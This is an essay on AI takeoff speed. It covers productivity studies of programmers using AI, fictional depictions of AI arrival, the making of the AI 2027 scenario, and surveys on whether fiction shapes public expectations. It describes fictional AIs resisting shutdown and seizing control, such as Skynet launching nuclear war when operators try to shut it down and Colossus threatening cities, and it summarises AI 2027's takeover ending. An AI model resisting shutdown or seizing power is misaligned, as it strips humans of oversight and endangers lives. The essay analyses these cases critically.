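AI that can do whole jobs would remove some of these delays. A company that buys an AI assistant has to decide which parts of each job to give it and retrain the staff. A remote AI worker could start with the same manuals, accounts and manager as a new employee, and learn the company's odd procedures instead of waiting for the company to change them. New companies could use AI workers from the start and take customers from slower competitors. But a hospital would still need someone to be legally responsible for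 a treatment, and regulators would still want evidence from patients.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of software developers said they used AI every day in 2026. Across the wider economy, people did only 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, and Todd expects that share to reach 12% by 2027. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of tasks, but programmers clearly adopted AI much faster than most workers.

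### What happened when programmers got AI

Programming is therefore the best place to look for weak links. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

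| Measure of output | After adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

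A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one software company, whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before the announcement. After comparing developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of other developers in the same month, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The company didn't assign the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also put no limit on spending, so it is an unusually favourable case.

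Much of the extra work fell on the reviewers. Each had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, though this measure would miss many kinds of fault. The use of AI also grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main tool rose about 20-fold per developer, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold.

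Randomised trials give firmer evidence, but they tested weaker tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three companies with 4,867 developers in total. Using an early code-completion tool raised the number of tasks developers finished by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

### From assistants to human-level AI

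In these studies, people still chose the projects, checked much of the code and decided when to publish it. Human-level AI could do all three, so we can't predict its effect from the ratio of 180% to 30%. The rapid spread of automated review suggests that companies will hand such steps over to AI once it seems good enough. But AI can't give people more hours in the day to use new apps, so Demirer and colleagues' finding about app use could hold even if AI did all the programming.

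The elasticity may be more useful for forecasting, if other industries resemble software. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks and the elasticity, σ, is 0.25. Output roughly doubles if no workers can move to the remaining tasks, and rises about 22-fold if all of them can. Over ten years, that is growth of about 8% a year in the first case and about 36% in the second, a rate Erdil and Besiroglu would count as explosive.

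## How fiction and popular scenarios depict the arrival of AI

Fiction writers imagined what cheap artificial workers would do to the economy long before economists modelled it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, an island factory mass-produces workers from an artificial living material. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, calls the play the first science fiction story about a machine rebellion. *R.U.R.* also introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour.

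In the first English translation, the factory's directors claim that a robot replaces two and a half workers and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. The general manager expects goods to become almost free within ten years. Ten years later, there are enough robots to kill everyone on Earth except one builder. But they can't make more, because the manager's wife has burned the only written instructions. With real AI, the slow step is making the chips to run it, since the AI itself is easy to copy.

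Most later stories involve far fewer machines. The table compares seven works by how soon the crisis arrives after a system first works, how many systems there are, and what the audience learns about hardware or cost.

| Work | Time until the crisis | Number of systems | Hardware and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1921) | More than ten years | Enough to defeat humanity | Cost per hour stated |
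| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Nine years | One on the spaceship and a twin on Earth | One room of the ship |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Days | Two, which join up | Huge halls inside a mountain |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | 25 days | One | A new type of processor |
| *Accelerando* (2005) | Decades | Vast numbers | Central to the plot |
| *Her* (2013) | Months | One for each customer | None shown |
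| *Ex Machina* (2014) | About a week, after several earlier models | One at a time | An artificial brain, with no cost given |

### A single moment of awakening

*Terminator 2* gives the most precise dates. The American military puts Skynet, its defence computer, online on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators try to shut it down, it starts a nuclear war. In *Colossus*, the US government gives control of its missiles to a computer, which almost immediately detects a Soviet counterpart. The two machines first exchange simple arithmetic, and within hours they move on to mathematics that no human knows. They then take over the world by threatening to destroy cities.

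An AI's sudden awakening gives a film a deadline and a scene in which everything changes. It also combines three events that could happen years apart: the machine becomes conscious, becomes much more capable than people, and stops obeying them. Only the gain in capability matters for the length of a takeoff.

Skynet's 25 days would be extremely fast even by the standards of people who expect an intelligence explosion. With the highest value of r that Davidson and Houlden considered, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency takes 15 months if the first doubling takes six months. For the same gain to take 25 days, the first doubling would have to take about ten days.

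Real AI has had no single moment like 2:14 a.m., when Skynet becomes self-aware in *Terminator 2*. Companies have released one model after another, and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people, grew from minutes to many hours in about three years. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) reports that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio thinks there may never be a moment when AI becomes AGI, because its abilities develop so unevenly.

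Goode finds a tipping point in all the best-known stories, including *2001*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*, but in some of them the tipping point has little to do with speed. In the film of *2001*, the computer HAL says it became operational in January 1992 (Clarke's novel gives 1997), about nine years before it kills most of the crew. HAL doesn't suddenly become more intelligent. In *Ex Machina*, the robot Ava follows several earlier models, and her inventor expects the real breakthrough to come with the next one. This series of models is much closer to how companies develop AI.

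### One machine or one inventor

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan owns a search-engine company but builds the AI Ava alone in a remote house. The novelist L. R. Lam, interviewed in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, says fiction often shows a single inventor, although science is far more collaborative. A lone inventor lets a film put the whole argument about AI into conversations between three or four people and gives the audience someone to blame. *Ex Machina* is more realistic about data. Nathan trains Ava on what people type into his search engine and on recordings he secretly took from the world's phones, which only someone who controls a very large company could do.

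A single machine or laboratory also gives the heroes something they can destroy. An astronaut stops HAL by removing its memory modules. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes try to prevent the war by destroying the work of the engineer designing Skynet's processor. Destroying one company's work wouldn't stop real AI for long, since several companies are within months of each other in their progress.

In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet is software that has already spread to millions of ordinary computers in offices and homes, so the heroes who look for its central computer find that there isn't one. The film depicts a compute overhang, although it doesn't explain how home computers could run such a program.

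*Her* comes closest to the way companies run language models. Theodore falls in love with his new operating system, Samantha, and eventually asks how many other people she is talking to. She says 8,316, and that she is in love with 641 of them. With the invented 100-billion-parameter model used earlier, 8,316 conversations would need only about 50 H100 chips if each had a context of 1,000 tokens, and about 5,000 chips if each had 100,000. Samantha is one mind that knows about all her conversations, whereas copies of a language model normally have no access to each other's.

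### Hardware and cost out of sight

The film *Her* never shows a data centre. Near the end, its AI operating systems write an upgrade that lets them run without matter, and then they leave. After the upgrade, hardware no longer limits how many of them could exist or how fast they could think. Leaving chip shortages out of the plot also keeps the film focused on its love story.

Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, told TechRadar that a fictional AI must be able to communicate to serve the story. A voice is enough for this, so writers can leave out the machinery behind it.

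*Colossus* is an exception, since the computer fills a mountain and has its own power supply. Even after taking over the world, it needs people to build it a larger successor on Crete. Real AI data centres are similar, and the largest in 2026 is called Colossus 2.

### Stories that break the pattern

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* follows three generations of a family through the twenty-first century. In the first chapter, newborn babies' brains still add more computing power to the world each day than new microprocessors do, but the microprocessors are expected to overtake them within a year. Over the following decades, machines take apart the inner planets to build more computers. The growth is enormous, but it takes most of a lifetime and always requires material.

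Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) also has no awakening. In the 1990s a large company sells its first robots, nursemaids that can't speak, and by the 2050s its machines manage the world economy. In Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people spend years raising digital creatures like children. The company that made them closes, the virtual world they live in becomes obsolete, and their owners struggle to pay to move them to a new one. Cost and slow learning are the main obstacles in the story.

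Goode's exceptions, such as Data in *Star Trek* and the robot in *Wall-E*, are exceptions because they are friendly, not because they arrive slowly. A fair selection of fiction doesn't support the claim that AI always arrives fast. Sudden arrivals are more common in famous films, while novels and stories have more room for decades of development.

### People who wrote both fiction and forecasts

Some of the people who shaped forecasts of AI also shaped these stories. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, and Marvin Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, the two discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically by having them learn, and nobody can understand the resulting brain in detail. The date was too early, but this is a good description of how companies now train AI.

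In the 1993 essay that contained his forecast, the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt they faced a wall across the future, because they couldn't write convincingly about minds far beyond their own. He avoided the problem in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) by inventing laws of nature that keep superintelligence out of Earth's part of the galaxy. Authors who want human characters in a distant future have a reason to slow AI down or remove it, whatever they expect to happen.

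In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) argues that science fiction inspires engineers but can also make ideas seem established when they aren't. Grba thinks the genre may help with thought experiments but can't provide valid forecasts, because it is drama written for a popular audience. This is a good reason not to take a date from a film, but a story written as a forecast can be tested against events.

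Daniel Kokotajlo wrote such a story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. It got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would reason step by step, that the United States would restrict chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that when he and others wrote stories about the future, many produced ordinary fiction about a character's day, while he wrote a timeline with dates.

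### How AI 2027 was made

*AI 2027* applies the same method with a larger team. In Filan's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They collected comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments.

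Each exercise takes 8 to 14 people about four hours, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. It starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group chose this point because it was the last part of the scenario that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most exercises end with superintelligence, but players have sometimes invaded Taiwan along the way, and in a few cases started a world war.

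In the published story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In 2028 and 2029, robots build factories that make more robots. In one ending, AI that doesn't share human goals kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and, with a good deal of luck, keeps its AI on humanity's side.

The authors chose a dated narrative for several reasons. Lifland says that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out each step, and that a story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. Specific claims also give critics something to dispute and can be checked against events later. While writing the story, the authors tried to find a happier ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't find one with believable politics.

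The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues avoids some of fiction's habits. It has no single night when an AI awakens, and a panel beside the text shows how computing power and other quantities change. One of its early models takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 200 times as much as GPT-4. But the story centres on one invented company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The AI researcher Max Harms objected that several companies would race each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a leader, and that a lead of a few months would mean a large gap in ability if AI were improving fast enough.

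### How people read it

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode on the group's next scenario, wrote that millions had read *AI 2027*. Neither figure shows how many people finished it. The American vice president, JD Vance, read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland says it got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases.

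Much of that attention went to the year, more than the authors had expected, and Lifland partly blames the title. Kokotajlo also encouraged this focus in his public statements. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes him predicting AI that is better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". The column describes the scenario as essentially rigorously researched science fiction.

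A story also can't show uncertainty as a graph can, because in a story something either happens in March or it doesn't. *AI 2027* put most of its caveats in the supplements, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, complained in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people had missed them. Lifland gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI has in the story. He also puts the chance that an AI with goals unlike ours would kill everyone below 50%.

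The most likely path leaves out events that are each unlikely, even when at least one of them will probably happen. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance of delaying AI. The most likely path includes none of these delays, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one will happen. This is one reason the authors' median dates were later than 2027.

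The story was also harder to update than a model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began and 2028 by the time it published. The story kept the earlier date because moving the plot by a year would, Lifland says, have required a lot of rewriting. In November 2025, after events had run somewhat behind the scenario, the team added a note to the website saying that it didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive.

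They had also accepted a bet on whether *AI 2027* would prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 story. They win $800 if it does and lose $100 if it doesn't, so they break even if their chance of winning is one in nine. They joked in their post about the bet that they were giving the money away, so they probably didn't consider the scenario a firm prediction.

### Scenarios with slower or managed progress

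Publishing several stories can stop readers from fixing on a single date. The European think tank CFG published a set of year-by-year scenarios with multiple endings, without predicting any one outcome. The AI Futures Project offered prizes of $2,500 for good alternatives to *AI 2027*, but Lifland was disappointed by how few high-quality ones people wrote.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project itself published a slower scenario, *AI 2040*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Each checks that the other is keeping to the deal, and companies in several countries develop AI slowly and in public, disclosing everything except the models' parameters.

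Even in this relatively slow scenario, the group's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the middle of the decade, according to Rodriguez and Cox. One reader objected that the plan depends on politicians accepting by 2028 that superintelligence is coming, and that it never considers whether a government that believed this would take over the AI companies.

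## Whether fiction changes what people expect

*Terminator 2* could change what viewers expect of AI even though they know it is fiction, because people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it. Critics blame science fiction both for making people expect far too much of AI and for making them dismiss real warnings that sound like a film. Researchers have some evidence about how fiction affects fear of AI and support for it, but very little about how it affects when people expect human-level AI to arrive.

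### How a story could mislead

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky described one way fiction could change what people expect. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe these stories, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when he said "suppose we build a very smart AI", they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened in another country.

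He also argues that a film makes people consider one possibility before they have any reason to single it out. Suppose there are about 1,000 equally plausible ways for AI to arrive. Evidence has to halve that number ten times to leave one, and after eight halvings only four are left. Most of the work therefore goes into finding the few possibilities worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that work.

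Detail can mislead people too. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario included the first group's event. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe.

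A film's plot might have five steps: an army builds an AI, gives it control of weapons, the AI starts pursuing its own goals, its operators try to shut it down, and it attacks them. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, each will look likely to the audience, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Each step would need a probability of about 87% for the sequence to have an even chance. Adding a sixth step with a 70% chance, such as a scene that explains the AI's motives, would make the plot more convincing but lower its probability to about 12%.

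The 17% applies only to this exact sequence, and an attack by AI could come about in other ways. If two other sequences were equally likely, and all three were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be over 40%. The conjunction fallacy is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt the outcome than to doubt a detailed plot.

### Fear and opposition

These arguments explain how fiction could affect people, but they don't show whether it does. Some of the best evidence comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

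The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an experiment published in 2018. As they explain in Good Authority, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half answered afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's views.

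Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Answering the questions about films first strengthened opposition only among the keenest viewers. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

People choose their own films, so heavy viewers may oppose the weapons for some other reason that also draws them to science fiction. The effect of question order is better evidence, because respondents didn't choose the order. It suggests that reminding fans about films can affect their answers, although a result from one small subgroup could be a coincidence. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the name made no difference to support for a campaign to ban the weapons. She thinks the name does affect press coverage,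 and that campaigners are responding to public fears rather than creating them.

The second study is about what kind of AI people imagine. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Most respondents thought AI could replace human jobs, and few thought it could feel emotion. Those who thought films and games portray AI realistically were more likely to see it as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that would take jobs or carry out surveillance.

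This could mean that films teach people what to expect, but it could equally mean that people who already expect a robot apocalypse find *The Terminator* realistic. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

### Support for AI

Asking the same people more than once helps with this problem. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) tracked changes in support for AI during 2020 in a nationally representative panel of Americans. Following technology news predicted the change. Watching science fiction predicted it only in combination with other habits, such as following the news or discussing technology with others. At the time, 55% of the news coverage examined presented AI as a means of social progress, and 33% presented it as a danger that could get out of control.

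An earlier experiment described by Brewer and colleagues may explain why the combination matters. Participants saw either menacing images, including Skynet and the film villain Ultron, or images of friendly robots. They also read about AI as a source of either progress or danger. Support was highest among those who saw friendly robots and read about progress, and lowest among those who saw the villains and read about danger. A film character may therefore affect opinion mainly when the news seems to confirm the impression it gives.

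Fiction can also make people feel that they understand a technology. Markus Appel and colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. Because the study included a comparison film, it is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of viewing habits. But the clearer idea isn't necessarily more accurate, since the robot in the film was invented.

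### Expected dates

None of these studies measured whether fiction changes when people expect human-level AI, or how long they think a takeoff would last. The most relevant evidence comes from *Envisioning AI futures*, for which Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. They held half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, and asked separately what they thought would really happen.

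Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Most could easily describe a bad future, often just by naming a film. Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with robots that cook and wash the dishes.

Most of the students thought science fiction exaggerated real problems. Only two considered it highly realistic, and six called it completely unrealistic. The students typically placed the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI.

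If fiction affects expected dates in this way, it makes them later, contrary to what critics who blame fiction for hype would expect. People may associate very capable AI with films, and films with the distant future. However, Vicsek and Pinter asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged distant dates, and they had no comparison group of people who had never heard of these films. The estimates of 100 to 200 years were also for uprisings and machine dictatorships, which could come long after human-level AI or never.

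In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own use of ChatGPT and similar tools. Some found the films less believable after using real AI, while others found them more believable because AI was progressing so quickly. Fiction probably affects expectations most when people have no other information about AI, so its influence may already be declining.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *Terminator 2* or a film without AI, then ask both groups a few weeks later when they expect human-level AI and how quickly it would improve after that. Because *Terminator 2* describes a 25-day takeoff, it might well change people's expectations about the speed of improvement more than their expectations about when human-level AI will arrive.

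### What the Swedish public expects

There is better evidence about what the public expects than about why. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of Swedish adults conducted between June and October 2024. Of the 4,046 people randomly selected, 1,026 took part. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and whether it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Those who said yes to either question then chose the period in which they expected it to happen.

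| Expected arrival | AI that does all jobs as well as people | Superintelligence beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6 to 10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11 to 20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

Most respondents thought neither would ever happen. Among the 28% who expected AI to do all jobs, the middle respondent expected it in 11 to 15 years. Few people expected it to be more than 20 years away, although the paper's abstract says they did. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a similar milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2116. The Swedes who expected it at all therefore expected it far sooner, but this comparison leaves out the large majority who answered "never".

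More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job, even though a superintelligence should be able to do most jobs. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, because people judged the more dramatic event more likely than a plainer one that it almost requires. But the answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a superintelligence might lack the body for physical jobs. Some respondents may also have been expressing a general worry about AI. In the group that most often expected uncontrollable superintelligence, about 70% also expected mass unemployment and serious damage to democracy.

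Older respondents tended to expect superintelligence sooner, and those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect it later. Both correlations are weak (−0.19 and 0.14), so age accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the answers and self-rated knowledge for about 2%. These figures cover only people who expected superintelligence at all. Gender and education had no significant relationship with any of the dates, and nothing predicted the date for AI that does all jobs. Fors Connolly and colleagues didn't ask about films, so their results can't show whether fiction affected these expectations.

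According to Nader and colleagues, Americans in a 2019 survey by Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person within ten years. In Sweden, only 13% of respondents expected AI to do all jobs within ten years. Expectations may differ between the countries, but the questions were also different. The Americans gave a probability, while the Swedes had to say whether AI would do all jobs. A Swede who saw a 40% chance would probably have said that it wouldn't, and would then appear in the table under "never".

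### Researchers, companies and officials

People who build or regulate AI watch the same films as everyone else, and their expectations matter more. Their references to fiction are easy to find, but showing that fiction changed a decision is much harder.

One of the clearest cases of fiction influencing a researcher comes from nuclear physics, though it rests on the researcher's own recollection. In 1932 Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which countries fight a war with "atomic bombs". He recalled that he took it as mere fiction, and that it didn't make him wonder whether such things could happen. But after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he kept his patent on it secret because, he said, he knew from Wells what it could lead to.

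Yudkowsky gives a much smaller example about AI from his own experience. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone argued that Vinge didn't expect brain–computer interfaces to add much intelligence, because the most advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that this character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised he was defending a claim about the real future with facts about a fictional character.

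Fiction also affects how companies present their products. TechRadar reports that many AI personas are modelled on characters from fiction. The novelist L. R. Lam warns that this may lead people to trust a chatbot's answers without checking them. Such trust would affect how capable people think today's AI is, and perhaps how soon they expect human-level AI, but nobody quoted in the article had measured either effect.

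Fiction's influence on names in the American military is well documented. Konaev's *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here* describes how, on 15 December 2020, the Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane with an AI co-pilot called ARTUµ, after the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2. The name doesn't show that the film affected how engineers designed the system or when they expected it to work.

Reynolds (2023) collected references to science fiction by senior defence officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what was in the mind of an armed machine. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, even bad ones. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, by contrast, told Congress that people wouldn't believe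 what military AI could do until they had seen it work, and that they had to learn it was "not just science fiction".

Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators makes a race for more advanced weapons seem necessary, and draws attention away from ordinary uses of AI such as analysing data and choosing targets. The quotations show that officials use films to explain their concerns, but not that the films caused them. Work could have worried about faster enemy weapons without seeing *The Terminator*. The collection isn't a systematic count, so it can't show how common such references are or whether officials who make them choose different policies. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter notes that many scholars assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. To help provide such data, she interviewed leading campaigners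 against autonomous weapons and attended their events.

### Distraction or preparation

Some people think fiction mostly makes it harder to think clearly about AI. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded from a workshop that exaggerated hopes and fears about AI could misinform public debate and affect funding and regulation. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories distract people from what the technology can do now. One said that vivid stories make the dangers of AGI easy to talk about, but that those dangers aren't necessarily the greatest risk.

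Yudkowsky takes the danger from superintelligence very seriously, but complains that films make people worry about the wrong version of it. *The Matrix* makes them imagine a long war between people and robot armies and ask who would win, so they overlook the many ways someone could design an AI and the possibility that a far more intelligent one would win without a fight. Bostrom points out that few films show humanity suddenly going extinct, however likely that might be, because it wouldn't be very entertaining.

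Vicsek and Pinter suggest that films may also lead people to dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. The students in their study tended to place such events more than a century away, which is consistent with this, but the researchers didn't test how anyone reacted to a warning.

Others think fiction helps people prepare. David Kirby, who studies the portrayal of science in films, argues that a film can act as a prototype by showing an imaginary technology in use, so audiences can see what it might be for. *Minority Report* (2002) showed a detective controlling a computer by moving his hands in the air. The film's scientific adviser, John Underkoffler, designed those gestures and later founded a company to build such a system. A film can also show a technology's dangers before anyone has to make decisions about it.

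Even Reynolds accepts that fictional scenarios can help military analysts break out of fixed ways of thinking. *WEAPONIZED AI NARRATIVES* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, treats stories about armed AI as speculative models and compares the risks in them with the features of existing weapons. In the exercises behind *AI 2027*, players also make decisions inside an invented future.

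The two views are compatible, because a story can show people that something is possible while giving them a poor idea of how likely it is or when it would happen. The films the Budapest students knew also prepared them for a narrow range of futures, nearly all bad. Some organisations are trying to widen that range. The Royal Society recommends a greater variety of stories and authors, but thinks that trying to control what people write would be neither achievable nor desirable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has run contests for stories about a plausible and good world in 2045.

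A forecast about AI is no more or less likely to be true because it resembles science fiction, though critics often dismiss forecasts on those grounds. Suppose someone gives a takeover by AI a 10% chance. Novelists would have written about machine rebellions whether or not one was ever going to happen, because rebellions make good drama, so learning about these stories should leave the estimate at 10%.

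Whether Szilard's chain reaction would work depended on how many neutrons each split atom released. In 1933 a critic could have dismissed atomic bombs as something out of a Wells novel. The novel even got important details wrong, since its bombs go on exploding for days, but neither its errors nor the resemblance affected whether the chain reaction would work.

The comparison with fiction is useful if it leads to a more specific objection. A critic could argue that *AI 2027* describes the most dramatic of the possible routes, or that its chain of dated events is too long to be likely. The critic could also give evidence that one step, such as AI learning to choose good research directions within a year, will take longer.
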